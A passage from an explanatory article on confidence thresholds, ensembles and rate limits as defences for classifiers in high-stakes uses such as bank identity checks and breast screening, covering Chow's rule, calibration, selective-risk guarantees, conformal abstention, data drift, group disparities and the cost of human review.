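# Confidence thresholds, ensembles and rate limits as defences for machine learning in high-stakes decisions

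## The decisions, the attackers and the measures

A classifier is a machine learning model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Hospitals use classifiers to read scans, payment companies use them to stop suspicious transfers, and banks and insurers use them to check identity documents and claims. All classifiers make mistakes on difficult inputs. Some also face attackers, who benefit from a mistake and try to cause one. The field of adversarial machine learning studies the methods these attackers use.

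Besides training a better model, operators can add defences that act while the model is in use. Three common ones are a confidence threshold, which withholds predictions with a low score; an ensemble, in which several models decide together; and a rate limit, which caps the number of inputs that one account, address or organisation may send in a given time. Thresholds leave some cases undecided, ensembles need more computing, and rate limits inconvenience honest users.

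The drawbacks of these defences are easiest to justify where a wrong decision is harmful and hard to reverse, such as accepting a forged identity document. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras* (2026), which summarises a report by the identity company Entrust, a verified account gives criminals access to funds, and they can reuse it for money laundering and further fraud. The losses may build for months. Turning away an honest applicant usually does less damage and is easier to put right, partly because honest applicants complain, which alerts the bank to the mistake.

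### What the model puts out and where each defence acts

At inference, a trained classifier takes a new input and produces a label and usually a score. A neural network typically computes one number per category, then rescales the numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. The category with the largest number becomes the label, and that number often serves as the confidence score. For a photographed passport, the output might be "genuine, 0.97".

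Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state the threshold rule using a function h that gives a label h(x) for the input x, a function g that gives a confidence score g(x), and a threshold τ that the operator picks. If g(x) ≥ τ, the system acts on h(x); otherwise it abstains. Abstention is also called rejection, and the system sends rejected cases elsewhere, usually to a person. A rejected passport is therefore one that the system has left undecided, not one that it has labelled as forged. The rule needs only a score that places doubtful cases below safe ones. The score is calibrated if it can also be read as a probability, so that about 90% of the predictions made at 0.9 are right.

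A threshold acts on a single output, and it can withhold a label but cannot correct one. An ensemble changes the model itself, so it can change the labels as well as the scores. A rate limit counts the documents each sender has submitted, regardless of what they look like. Neither a threshold nor an ensemble uses that count.

Researchers have given the model far more attention than the stream. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that all 31 defences against altered inputs in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either filter inputs or strengthen the model. They argue that a deployed model is a small component of a larger system, whose other parts can also stop an attack.

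### An invented example: a bank's identity check

A hypothetical bank that opens accounts online receives photographs of 10,000 identity documents a day, 100 of them forged. A model labels each document genuine or forged and is right 95% of the time, so it makes 500 errors a day.

The 95% accuracy figure is misleading, because a program that labelled every document genuine would be right 99% of the time. Only 100 documents are forged, so at least 400 of the 500 errors must affect honest applicants. If the model has the same error rate on forged and genuine documents, it misses 5 forgeries and labels 495 genuine documents as forged. Only 95 of the 590 documents it labels as forged would then really be forged.

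A forgery rate of 1% is plausible, though a little low. AU10TIX's *AI-Generated Identity Fraud Dominates Financial Services as Confirmed Fraud Rates Rise* (2026), a press release from a company that sells identity checks, gives a confirmed fraud rate of 2.11% in banking and 0.95% on trading platforms.

Real error rates for document checks come from a 2025 test commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's software accepted 0.88% of the forgeries and refused 3.15% of the genuine documents, while Incode's accepted 13.79% and refused 0.6%. The table applies these rates to the invented bank's day.

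| Error rates | Forgeries accepted, of 100 | Genuine documents refused, of 9,900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, 5% on both groups | 5 | 495 | 95.0% |
| Microblink's rates | 1 | 312 | 96.9% |
| Incode's rates | 14 | 59 | 99.3% |

Incode's rates give higher overall accuracy than Microblink's. Each day they wrongly refuse about 250 fewer honest applicants but accept about 13 more forgeries. The bank should therefore prefer Microblink's rates if an accepted forgery harms it more than roughly 20 wrongful refusals.

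A system can also make both kinds of error often. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one of the seven systems in the same test refused over 97% of the genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of the forgeries. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, so another mix of documents would change all of these figures.

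### Ordinary errors and attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes inaccuracy from attacks, which it treats as deliberate interference. A model that calls a genuine passport forged because of glare has made an ordinary error. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model misclassify it.

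An operator can estimate the rate of ordinary errors from a test set, as long as future documents resemble it. But an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails and reuses any it finds. Suppose that forgers targeting the invented bank discover an alteration that always passes. All 100 forgeries now get through, the day's errors rise from 500 to 595, and accuracy falls from 95% to just over 94%. Someone who watched only the accuracy figure could easily mistake this for ordinary variation.

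Attacks on identity checks are common, and many are crude. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, submitted deepfakes or held up pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had used wigs to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud.

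The subtle, mathematically optimised alterations common in research are harder to find in real attacks. The security researcher Apruzzese (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from them. He then examined a security company's working detector of phishing websites, which classed some 9,000 samples as uncertain in July 2022 alone. That detector combines two of the three defences, since it is an ensemble and sends uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain samples, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

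An incident database holds only the attacks that victims noticed and disclosed, so the absence of an attack from it is weak evidence that the attack doesn't happen. The phishing data is better evidence, and it suggests that an operator should prepare first for people who try simple tricks repeatedly. In Entrust's figures, physical counterfeits still make up 61.1% of fraudulent documents, although the company's detections of deepfakes rose 165% in a year.

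### What attackers want and what they can see

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property the attacker violates. In an integrity attack, the attacker seeks a wrong decision, such as an accepted forgery. In a privacy attack, the attacker seeks restricted information, which may be the model itself. In model extraction, for example, the attacker collects the model's answers to many inputs and uses them to build a copy. In an availability attack, the attacker tries to deprive other people of timely and reliable service. A confidence threshold gives attackers a way to do this, because anyone who can produce documents that score just below it can fill the bank's review queue with rejected cases. Raising the threshold makes it harder to get a wrong acceptance but easier to flood the queue.

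Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, they know almost nothing about its inner workings and can at most send queries, where a query is one input and the model's answer to it. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge. Black-box attackers who receive confidence scores can use score-based attacks, while those who see only the label are limited to decision-based attacks. Both are query-based attacks, which use the model's answers to improve an input step by step.

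A transfer attack avoids most or all of that traffic. The attacker trains a substitute model, prepares the altered input on it and then tries the result on the real target. *Input threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists such an attack as needing zero queries to the target. The invented bank can withhold scores from applicants and limit their attempts, but this would not hinder someone who prepares a forgery this way.

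Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a tester should grant the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues want defences tested against strong adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it. Past results support them, since published defences have often fallen to a stronger attack soon afterwards, and a single study circumvented 13 of them. Eykholt and colleagues answer that the usual test also gives the attacker free and unlimited access to the model, which real systems do not offer.

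The critics' main example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, opens extra records to disguise the one they want. When the attacker could see the whole access log, the wanted access got past the detector 77% of the time and the covering accesses 100% of the time. With a partial view, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. Even that partial view was unrealistically large. By the critics' count, 30% of one week's log is 24,749 accesses, whereas a physician who sees 20 patients a day would witness 140 in a seven-day week.

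The two positions are compatible if testers treat an attacker's knowledge and access separately. Secrets leak, so a defence should work even when attackers know about it. But a test that allows unlimited queries leaves out the rate limit. A fair test of the three defences uses an attacker who knows the threshold, the ensemble and the limit, and whose queries all count against that limit.

### Coverage, risk, success and cost

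Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives both as formulas. Let a(x) be 1 when the system acts on its prediction for x and 0 when it rejects the case, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Then:

coverage = average of a(x)

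selective risk = average of (loss × a(x)) ÷ coverage

Suppose the invented bank sets a threshold that sends 1,000 of its 10,000 documents to staff, and that 180 of the remaining 9,000 decisions are wrong. Coverage is 90% and selective risk is 180 ÷ 9,000, or 2%. The staff receive the other 320 documents the model got wrong, along with 680 it got right. Like accuracy, selective risk combines accepted forgeries and refused customers, so the bank needs to count the two separately.

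Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. It means little unless you also know how many tries the attacker gets. If each forgery has a 5% chance of passing and the chances are independent, a forger with 20 tries has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are seldom independent, because a forgery that has failed once will tend to fail again, and a forger who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than in this calculation.

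An attacker uses queries, accounts, computation and money, and risks being caught. Research papers have mostly reported the total number of queries, because that is easy to count. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out that queries the system flags as bad are worse for the attacker than other queries, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. Existing decision-based attacks produce a great many flagged queries. Their redesigned attacks cut that number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some need far more queries overall.

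*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the unflagged queries are not free either, since stealthy attacks can send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. With two prices the bill is:

query cost = flagged queries × price of a flagged query + unflagged queries × price of an unflagged query

If there are a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, the unflagged queries cost more in total unless a flagged query costs more than 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

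Computation is probably the attacker's smallest expense. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning systems, lists free toolkits for crafting adversarial examples and free or rented cloud processors to run them on. Accounts are more expensive at a bank, where each one needs a new and believable identity. The risk of being caught is the hardest to put a price on, and it rises with every flagged document that investigators can trace to the same person.

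For an attacker who wants money, these costs matter relative to what a successful attack earns. If an attempt at the invented bank costs a forger $50 and 5% of attempts succeed, each verified account costs $1,000 on average. Lowering the success rate to 1% raises that to $5,000. Some forgeries would still get through, but forgers who earn less than $5,000 per account would lose money on average.

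## How rejecting low-confidence predictions changes accuracy

At the invented bank, each document that the confidence threshold leaves undecided takes up staff time and keeps an applicant waiting. The best threshold therefore depends on how these burdens compare with the harm of a wrong decision. C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read characters, worked out this relation in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

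### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, a right decision cost nothing and a rejection cost d. Let p be the probability that the model's top label is right. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting the case costs d. Acting is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when

1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d.

Chow's rule is to act only when the top class probability is at least 1 − d, where d is the loss from a rejection if an error has a loss of 1. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. If a rejection is a hundredth as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Acting on a document with a top class probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, so the system should act on it when d is 0.2 and reject it when d is 0.01.

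The system only has to determine which side of the threshold a probability falls on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

This form of the rule treats all errors alike, which doesn't suit the bank. Suppose that a review costs $5, wrongly refusing a customer costs $50 and accepting a forgery costs $1,000. The same comparison then gives two thresholds. The bank should accept a document only if the probability of forgery is at most 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. It should refuse one only if the probability that it is genuine is at most 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. Staff should review anything in between, assuming that they decide correctly. A passport that the model labels "genuine, 0.97" would therefore go to staff.

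Chow's rule also assumes that p is the true probability. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates of p are very inaccurate.

### Softmax scores and temperature scaling

A neural network's confidence score usually serves as the estimate of p. The softmax function computes the scores from the network's raw numbers z:

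p(label j) = exp(z_j) ÷ sum of exp(z_k) over all labels k

If a classifier's raw outputs are 3.5 for "genuine" and 0 for "forged", the softmax score for "genuine" is 0.97. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that when such scores are calibrated, the largest one is the best score to apply a threshold to. Softmax scores are often not calibrated. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. On 1,000 held-out images, its average confidence was 98.1%, but its accuracy was 92.4%.

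Temperature scaling is the most common fix. The operator divides all the raw numbers by one constant T before applying the softmax, and chooses T on labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy. With T = 2, the passport's score drops from 0.97 to 0.85. Dividing by T doesn't change which number is largest, so the label stays the same.

With only two labels, temperature scaling also keeps the cases in the same order. A passport that scored higher than another before scaling still does afterwards, so a bank that rejects the lowest-scoring 15% rejects the same documents. With more labels, the order can change a little. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks that sort images into 100 categories. Calibration improved on all three, but the trade-off between coverage and accuracy hardly changed.

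Calibration and ranking are therefore separate qualities, and an overconfident model can still rank its predictions well. Chow's rule needs calibrated scores because it compares them with a cost. An operator who sets the threshold by trial on labelled data needs only good ranking. Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and 700 of those errors were among the 5,000 images it was least confident about.

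### Confidence in language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list, so its answer often has no single probability. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes three substitutes: the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word), how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times, and the confidence it states as a number when asked.

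Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on eight datasets and found that they were most overconfident on the tasks they did worst. Average confidence, measured with scores that included token probabilities and agreement, was between 74% and 97%. The error rate ranged from 3%, on extracting data into a fixed format, to 80%, on one set of open questions.

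*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether a model's repeated answers to a question are correct when they agree, using 265,000 answers, 50 to each question in each run. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model in the same family, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. An exploratory check on three of Anthropic's Claude models found the same overconfidence. The cause is uncertain, but training may contribute. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

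Models differ greatly in how informative their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the weakest scored 0.367. Small models' stated confidence can be even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters claim near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time,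 whether or not they are right.

None of the three methods is clearly the best. When Ding compared them on 50 questions, agreement tracked correctness slightly better than the others, but the margins of error overlapped widely. Extra training can bring a model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training reduced the gap between the two from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The confidence score was the average that a model stated across the runs that gave its most common answer. An 18-point gap is still far too large for Chow's rule, so an operator who uses a language model should measure its errors at each threshold rather than take the score at face value.

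### The risk-coverage curve

To measure errors at each threshold, the operator runs the model on labelled cases, sorts them from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the top 50%, the top 70%, and so on. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The table gives five points on the curve for Gogulapati's classifier, with cases ranked by its softmax score.

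| Coverage | Images decided | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 283 | 3.14% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% |

If confidence scores ranked the predictions perfectly, all 708 errors would be at the bottom, and the classifier could decide almost 93% of the images without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot compare real models with this ideal and attribute the shortfall to inherently ambiguous images, models too simple for the task, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, small samples, and flaws in training or changes in the data.

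Suppose the invented bank sets a threshold at which the model decides 85% of documents and is right on 99% of those. It makes 8,500 decisions a day with 85 errors, and 1,500 documents go to staff. Without a threshold there were 500 errors, so the other 415 are among the rejected documents. The model had labelled the remaining 1,085 rejected documents correctly, so most of the documents staff check didn't need checking.

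The threshold in the previous section gave 90% coverage and 180 errors. Lowering coverage to 85% sends staff another 500 documents and removes 95 errors, so the model had got 19% of the extra documents wrong. By Chow's reasoning, the change is worthwhile if a review costs less than 19% of what an error costs. The model had got 32% of the first 1,000 rejected documents wrong, and this share will usually keep falling as coverage is lowered further.

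Some rejections are unavoidable even with a perfect ranking. If the model's overall error rate is μ and the target is α, the best possible system rejects only errors. Rejecting a share r then leaves an error rate of (μ − r) ÷ (1 − r), and setting that equal to α gives

r = (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α).

Kotte proposes computing this minimum first, because no choice of score or threshold can get below it. For the bank, with μ = 5% and α = 1%, the minimum is about 4%, or some 400 documents a day. The bank rejects nearly four times as many because its ranking is imperfect.

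Rejecting low-confidence predictions can reduce total errors without reducing the number of accepted forgeries. If the model is highly confident that the 5 forgeries it misses each day are genuine, the threshold stops none of them, even though total errors fall from 500 to 85.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 1% error on a sample may do worse on later documents, particularly if the operator tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for this and works with any model and any confidence score.

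1. The operator sets aside m labelled cases that played no part in training, then chooses a target risk r* and a small probability of failure δ.
2. The procedure sorts the cases by confidence and takes the score in the middle as its first threshold.
3. It counts the n cases that pass this threshold and the k errors among them, and calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below r*, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps.
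5. It returns the last threshold together with its bound.

The bound b in step 3 is the solution of

sum over j from 0 to k of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ ÷ log₂ m,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, and log₂ m is rounded up. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. The procedure therefore picks b so high that a result this good would be a rare stroke of luck. Dividing δ by the number of steps makes up for the fact that each threshold tried is another chance to be lucky.

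With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than b. This probability is over random draws of the m cases, so δ = 0.05 means that up to about one operator in twenty would draw a sample that gives too low a bound. It doesn't mean that each document has a 95% chance of a correct decision. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, b may be far from the target.

Suppose the bank sets aside 10,000 labelled documents and the search ends at the threshold above, with 85 errors among 8,500 accepted documents. For δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate among accepted documents is about 1.3%. With 2,000 documents and the same proportions, 17 errors among 1,700 accepted, the bound is about 1.8%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, the bank has to choose a threshold that does better than 1% on its sample. If it sets aside 1,000 documents, about 530 must pass the threshold,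 even with no errors among them, to give that guarantee.

The procedure's best-known result, from 2017, is on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to ResNet-50, a standard image network, and counted an answer as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. With about 25,000 images set aside and δ = 0.001, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% while the network decided 59% of new images. The measured error was 1.9%. When only the single best guess counted, the network decided 26% of images at the same 2% target.

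Later work has kept the same method but tried to improve the confidence score. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. Some train a network to abstain as an extra label, and others train a separate part of the network to select cases. No method was consistently best, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant, so an operator loses little by starting with the plain softmax score. Gogulapati's results also support this, since adding a measure of how far an image lies from typical examples of its category made the ranking worse.

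The amount of labelled data matters more. With a target of at most 5% error, Gogulapati could guarantee the target at 71% coverage with 250 labelled images, 81% with 500 and 85% with 1,000. The measured error at 85% coverage was 2%, so the threshold was much stricter than it had to be. One reason is that the bound had to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. Geifman and El-Yaniv reached 96% coverage at the same target with about 5,000 labelled images of the same kind, but they used a different network. Gogulapati trained only one network, so the percentages could differ on another run.

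### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use a labelled sample to give guarantees without assuming the data follow a particular distribution. Conformal abstention applies these methods to the choice between answering and abstaining. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) used it to decide when a language model should say "I don't know". The paper sampled several answers to each question, had the model judge how similar they were, and set the threshold for abstaining to bound the rate of false answers.

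The methods still work much as they did in 2017. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), for example, measures the errors on a calibration set, computes an upper bound and keeps the most permissive threshold that meets the target. The methods differ mainly in the quantity they bound. The 2024 method bounds the probability that the system answers and is wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for bounding the probability that the system is wrong, given that it answers.

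The bank's model decided 8,500 of 10,000 documents and got 85 wrong, which is 0.85% of all documents and 1% of those it decided. If it had decided only 2,000 documents and still got 85 wrong, the errors would still be 0.85% of all documents, but 4.25% of those it decided. A customer who receives a decision cares about the error rate among decided documents.

Sometimes it is also impossible to guarantee that a threshold will meet the target error rate. Kotte compared three kinds of bound on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the bounds could certify a threshold in only 51, 72 and 80 of these combinations. In most of the others, the model was wrong too often. On question answering, the models had an average error rate of 62%, so they would have had to abstain on at least 58% of questions to meet a 10% target.

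### When the data change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. At the bank, a redesigned passport, a new phone camera or a marketing campaign abroad could break that assumption. A forger who alters documents until they score highly could also break it.

When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Rabanser and Papernot found that the trade-off between accuracy and the share of predictions kept worsened steadily as they corrupted images more severely. It also worsened in cancer detection when the test scans came from a different hospital from the training scans. The models became confident in wrong predictions, so a threshold no longer separated easy cases from hard ones.

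One response is to keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. In Kotte's tests, this cut the rate of violations from 60% to 4% when the data drifted gradually. It failed on the same 14 of the 16 abrupt changes, whatever the size of the adjustment. A stricter monitor, which was given the right answer to every case, did not certify any of the 16, the safe outcome.

Operators seldom learn the right answer to every case. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method that needs only a thumbs up or down on the answers the system gives. In each round it picks a threshold at random, favouring those that have done well. One reaction provides evidence about many thresholds, because every threshold below the answer's confidence would have allowed the same answer. The total excess of errors over the target grows at most with the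 square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the average excess. This holds even if an opponent picks the questions. However, the bank would get such feedback unevenly, because successful forgers don't complain as refused customers do.

Coverage gives an earlier warning, because measuring it requires no labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how much coverage should vary if the data stay the same and treats anything outside that range as a sign of change. If the bank's model normally decides 85% of documents and one week decides 78%, something about the documents has probably changed. This method misses changes that leave confidence high, including forgeries that the model confidently accepts.

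### Groups for whom rejection makes things worse

Even when the data stay the same, the guarantee covers only the average case. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested rejection on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In the chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, many of whom are still undiagnosed.

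Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models rejected more cases, but accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy did not always rise. It fell steadily on celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered halved, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

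This happens because a threshold removes only the cases with the lowest scores, and the model makes some of its errors with high confidence. If a model relies on a misleading cue, it is often confidently wrong about people for whom the cue fails, and less sure when it gets them right. Among these people, rejection then removes more right answers than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong decisions but rejected cases without regard to group. The real models performed substantially worse on the group with the lowest accuracy.

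The same thing could happen at the bank without affecting its headline figure. Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 documents are driving licences in an old format, and the model gets 60 of them wrong.

| | Documents | Errors with no threshold | Decided by the model | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old licences | 200 | 60 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All others | 9,800 | 440 (4.5%) | 8,400 | 45 (0.5%) |
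| Total | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 8,500 | 85 (1%) |

The total is again 85 errors in 8,500 decisions, but holders of old licences now face a higher error rate. They make up 2% of applicants and account for nearly half of the remaining errors. The bank would notice this only if it measured their error rate separately.

Jones and colleagues had some success with training that aims for equal accuracy across groups before any predictions are rejected. Rejecting those models' low-confidence predictions then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires the developer to know the groups in advance and label the training data by group.

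Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three small language models, with multiple-choice questions grouped by features such as difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds, each with its own bound, never exceeded the budget in 500 trials for the two more accurate models on the easier of two benchmarks, but they reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder benchmark, one of these two models answered no questions, and the other still slightly exceeded its budget for the worst group.

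## What happens to the rejected cases

A stricter threshold sends more cases to people, who also make mistakes. The model's 85 errors a day at the invented bank are in addition to those that staff make on the 1,500 documents they decide.

### The accuracy of the whole system

The model and the reviewers each affect the system's accuracy in proportion to the cases they decide:

system accuracy = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

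Reviewer accuracy here means the share of rejected cases that the reviewers get right. If the bank's staff are right on 95% of them, system accuracy is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.95, or 98.4%. The model makes 85 errors and the staff make 75, for a total of 160, compared with 500 if the model decides everything. Staff who checked all 10,000 documents with the same 95% accuracy would also make 500 errors.

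The model would have labelled 1,085 of the 1,500 rejected documents (72%) correctly. Review therefore reduces total errors if staff label more than 72% of those documents correctly, and each percentage point above that removes 15 errors a day.

| Reviewer accuracy on rejected documents | Staff errors | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75 | 160 |
| 90% | 150 | 235 |
| 85% | 225 | 310 |
| 72% | 415 | 500 |

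At three minutes a document, the 1,500 reviews take 75 hours a day, or about 13 people reviewing for six hours each. The 50 hours spent on the 1,000 documents the model is least sure of reduce the day's errors by 270, and the other 25 hours reduce them by only 70. If the bank kept raising the threshold, it would eventually reject documents on which the model errs less often than the staff, and reviewing those documents would add errors.

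### Evidence from breast screening

The best field evidence on dividing cases between a model and people comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most images show no cancer and radiologists are scarce. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening supported by a model.

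*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a model gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were instructed to display the model's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of their reading.

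The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported that outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| | With the model | Double reading without it |
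|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, so 338 ÷ (338 + 82) gives 80.5%. With the model, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this difference is less certain because the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result still met the trial's stated aim of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher.

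The trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so its results can't show which change raised sensitivity. At least one radiologist read each image, so the model decided no cases alone and, strictly speaking, its coverage was zero. The results support using a score to choose which images a second person should read, but they provide little evidence about letting a model decide alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, adds that the higher detection rate comes from one randomised trial of one system in one country.

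The German PRAIM study came closer to rejection in the sense used here. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two thresholds. The model tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal, flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists still read every examination, and they saw the warning about a flagged one only if they had already judged it normal. Among 461,818 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with the model and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using the model.

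PRAIM is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the model. Some used it for the examinations tagged normal and switched back to their usual software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues' estimate depends on their statistical correction for this.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without the model, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those 154,891 examinations, roughly one in 7,700. That figure excludes cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed, which would come to light only later.

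### Why rejected cases are harder than average

A threshold rejects the documents that are difficult for the model. Many of them are difficult for people too, since glare or a blurred photograph hides the same details from everyone. Others are difficult only for the model, such as an old driving licence in a format that was rare in the training data. A clerk who has handled old licences for years may be able to check one in a few seconds. Human review helps most with these documents.

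The remaining cases can take longer to read. In the German data, radiologists using the model spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Among the women screened with the model, 59% of examinations had the normal tag. Removing those examinations would therefore have saved only about 46% of the reading time.

The bank would make the same mistake if it based its staffing on the time an average document takes. It could also overestimate its reviewers' accuracy. Staff who are right on 95% of randomly chosen documents may be right on only 85% of the rejected ones, which would raise the day's errors from 160 to 310. The bank should measure their accuracy on past rejected documents whose true status is now known.

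### Learning when to defer

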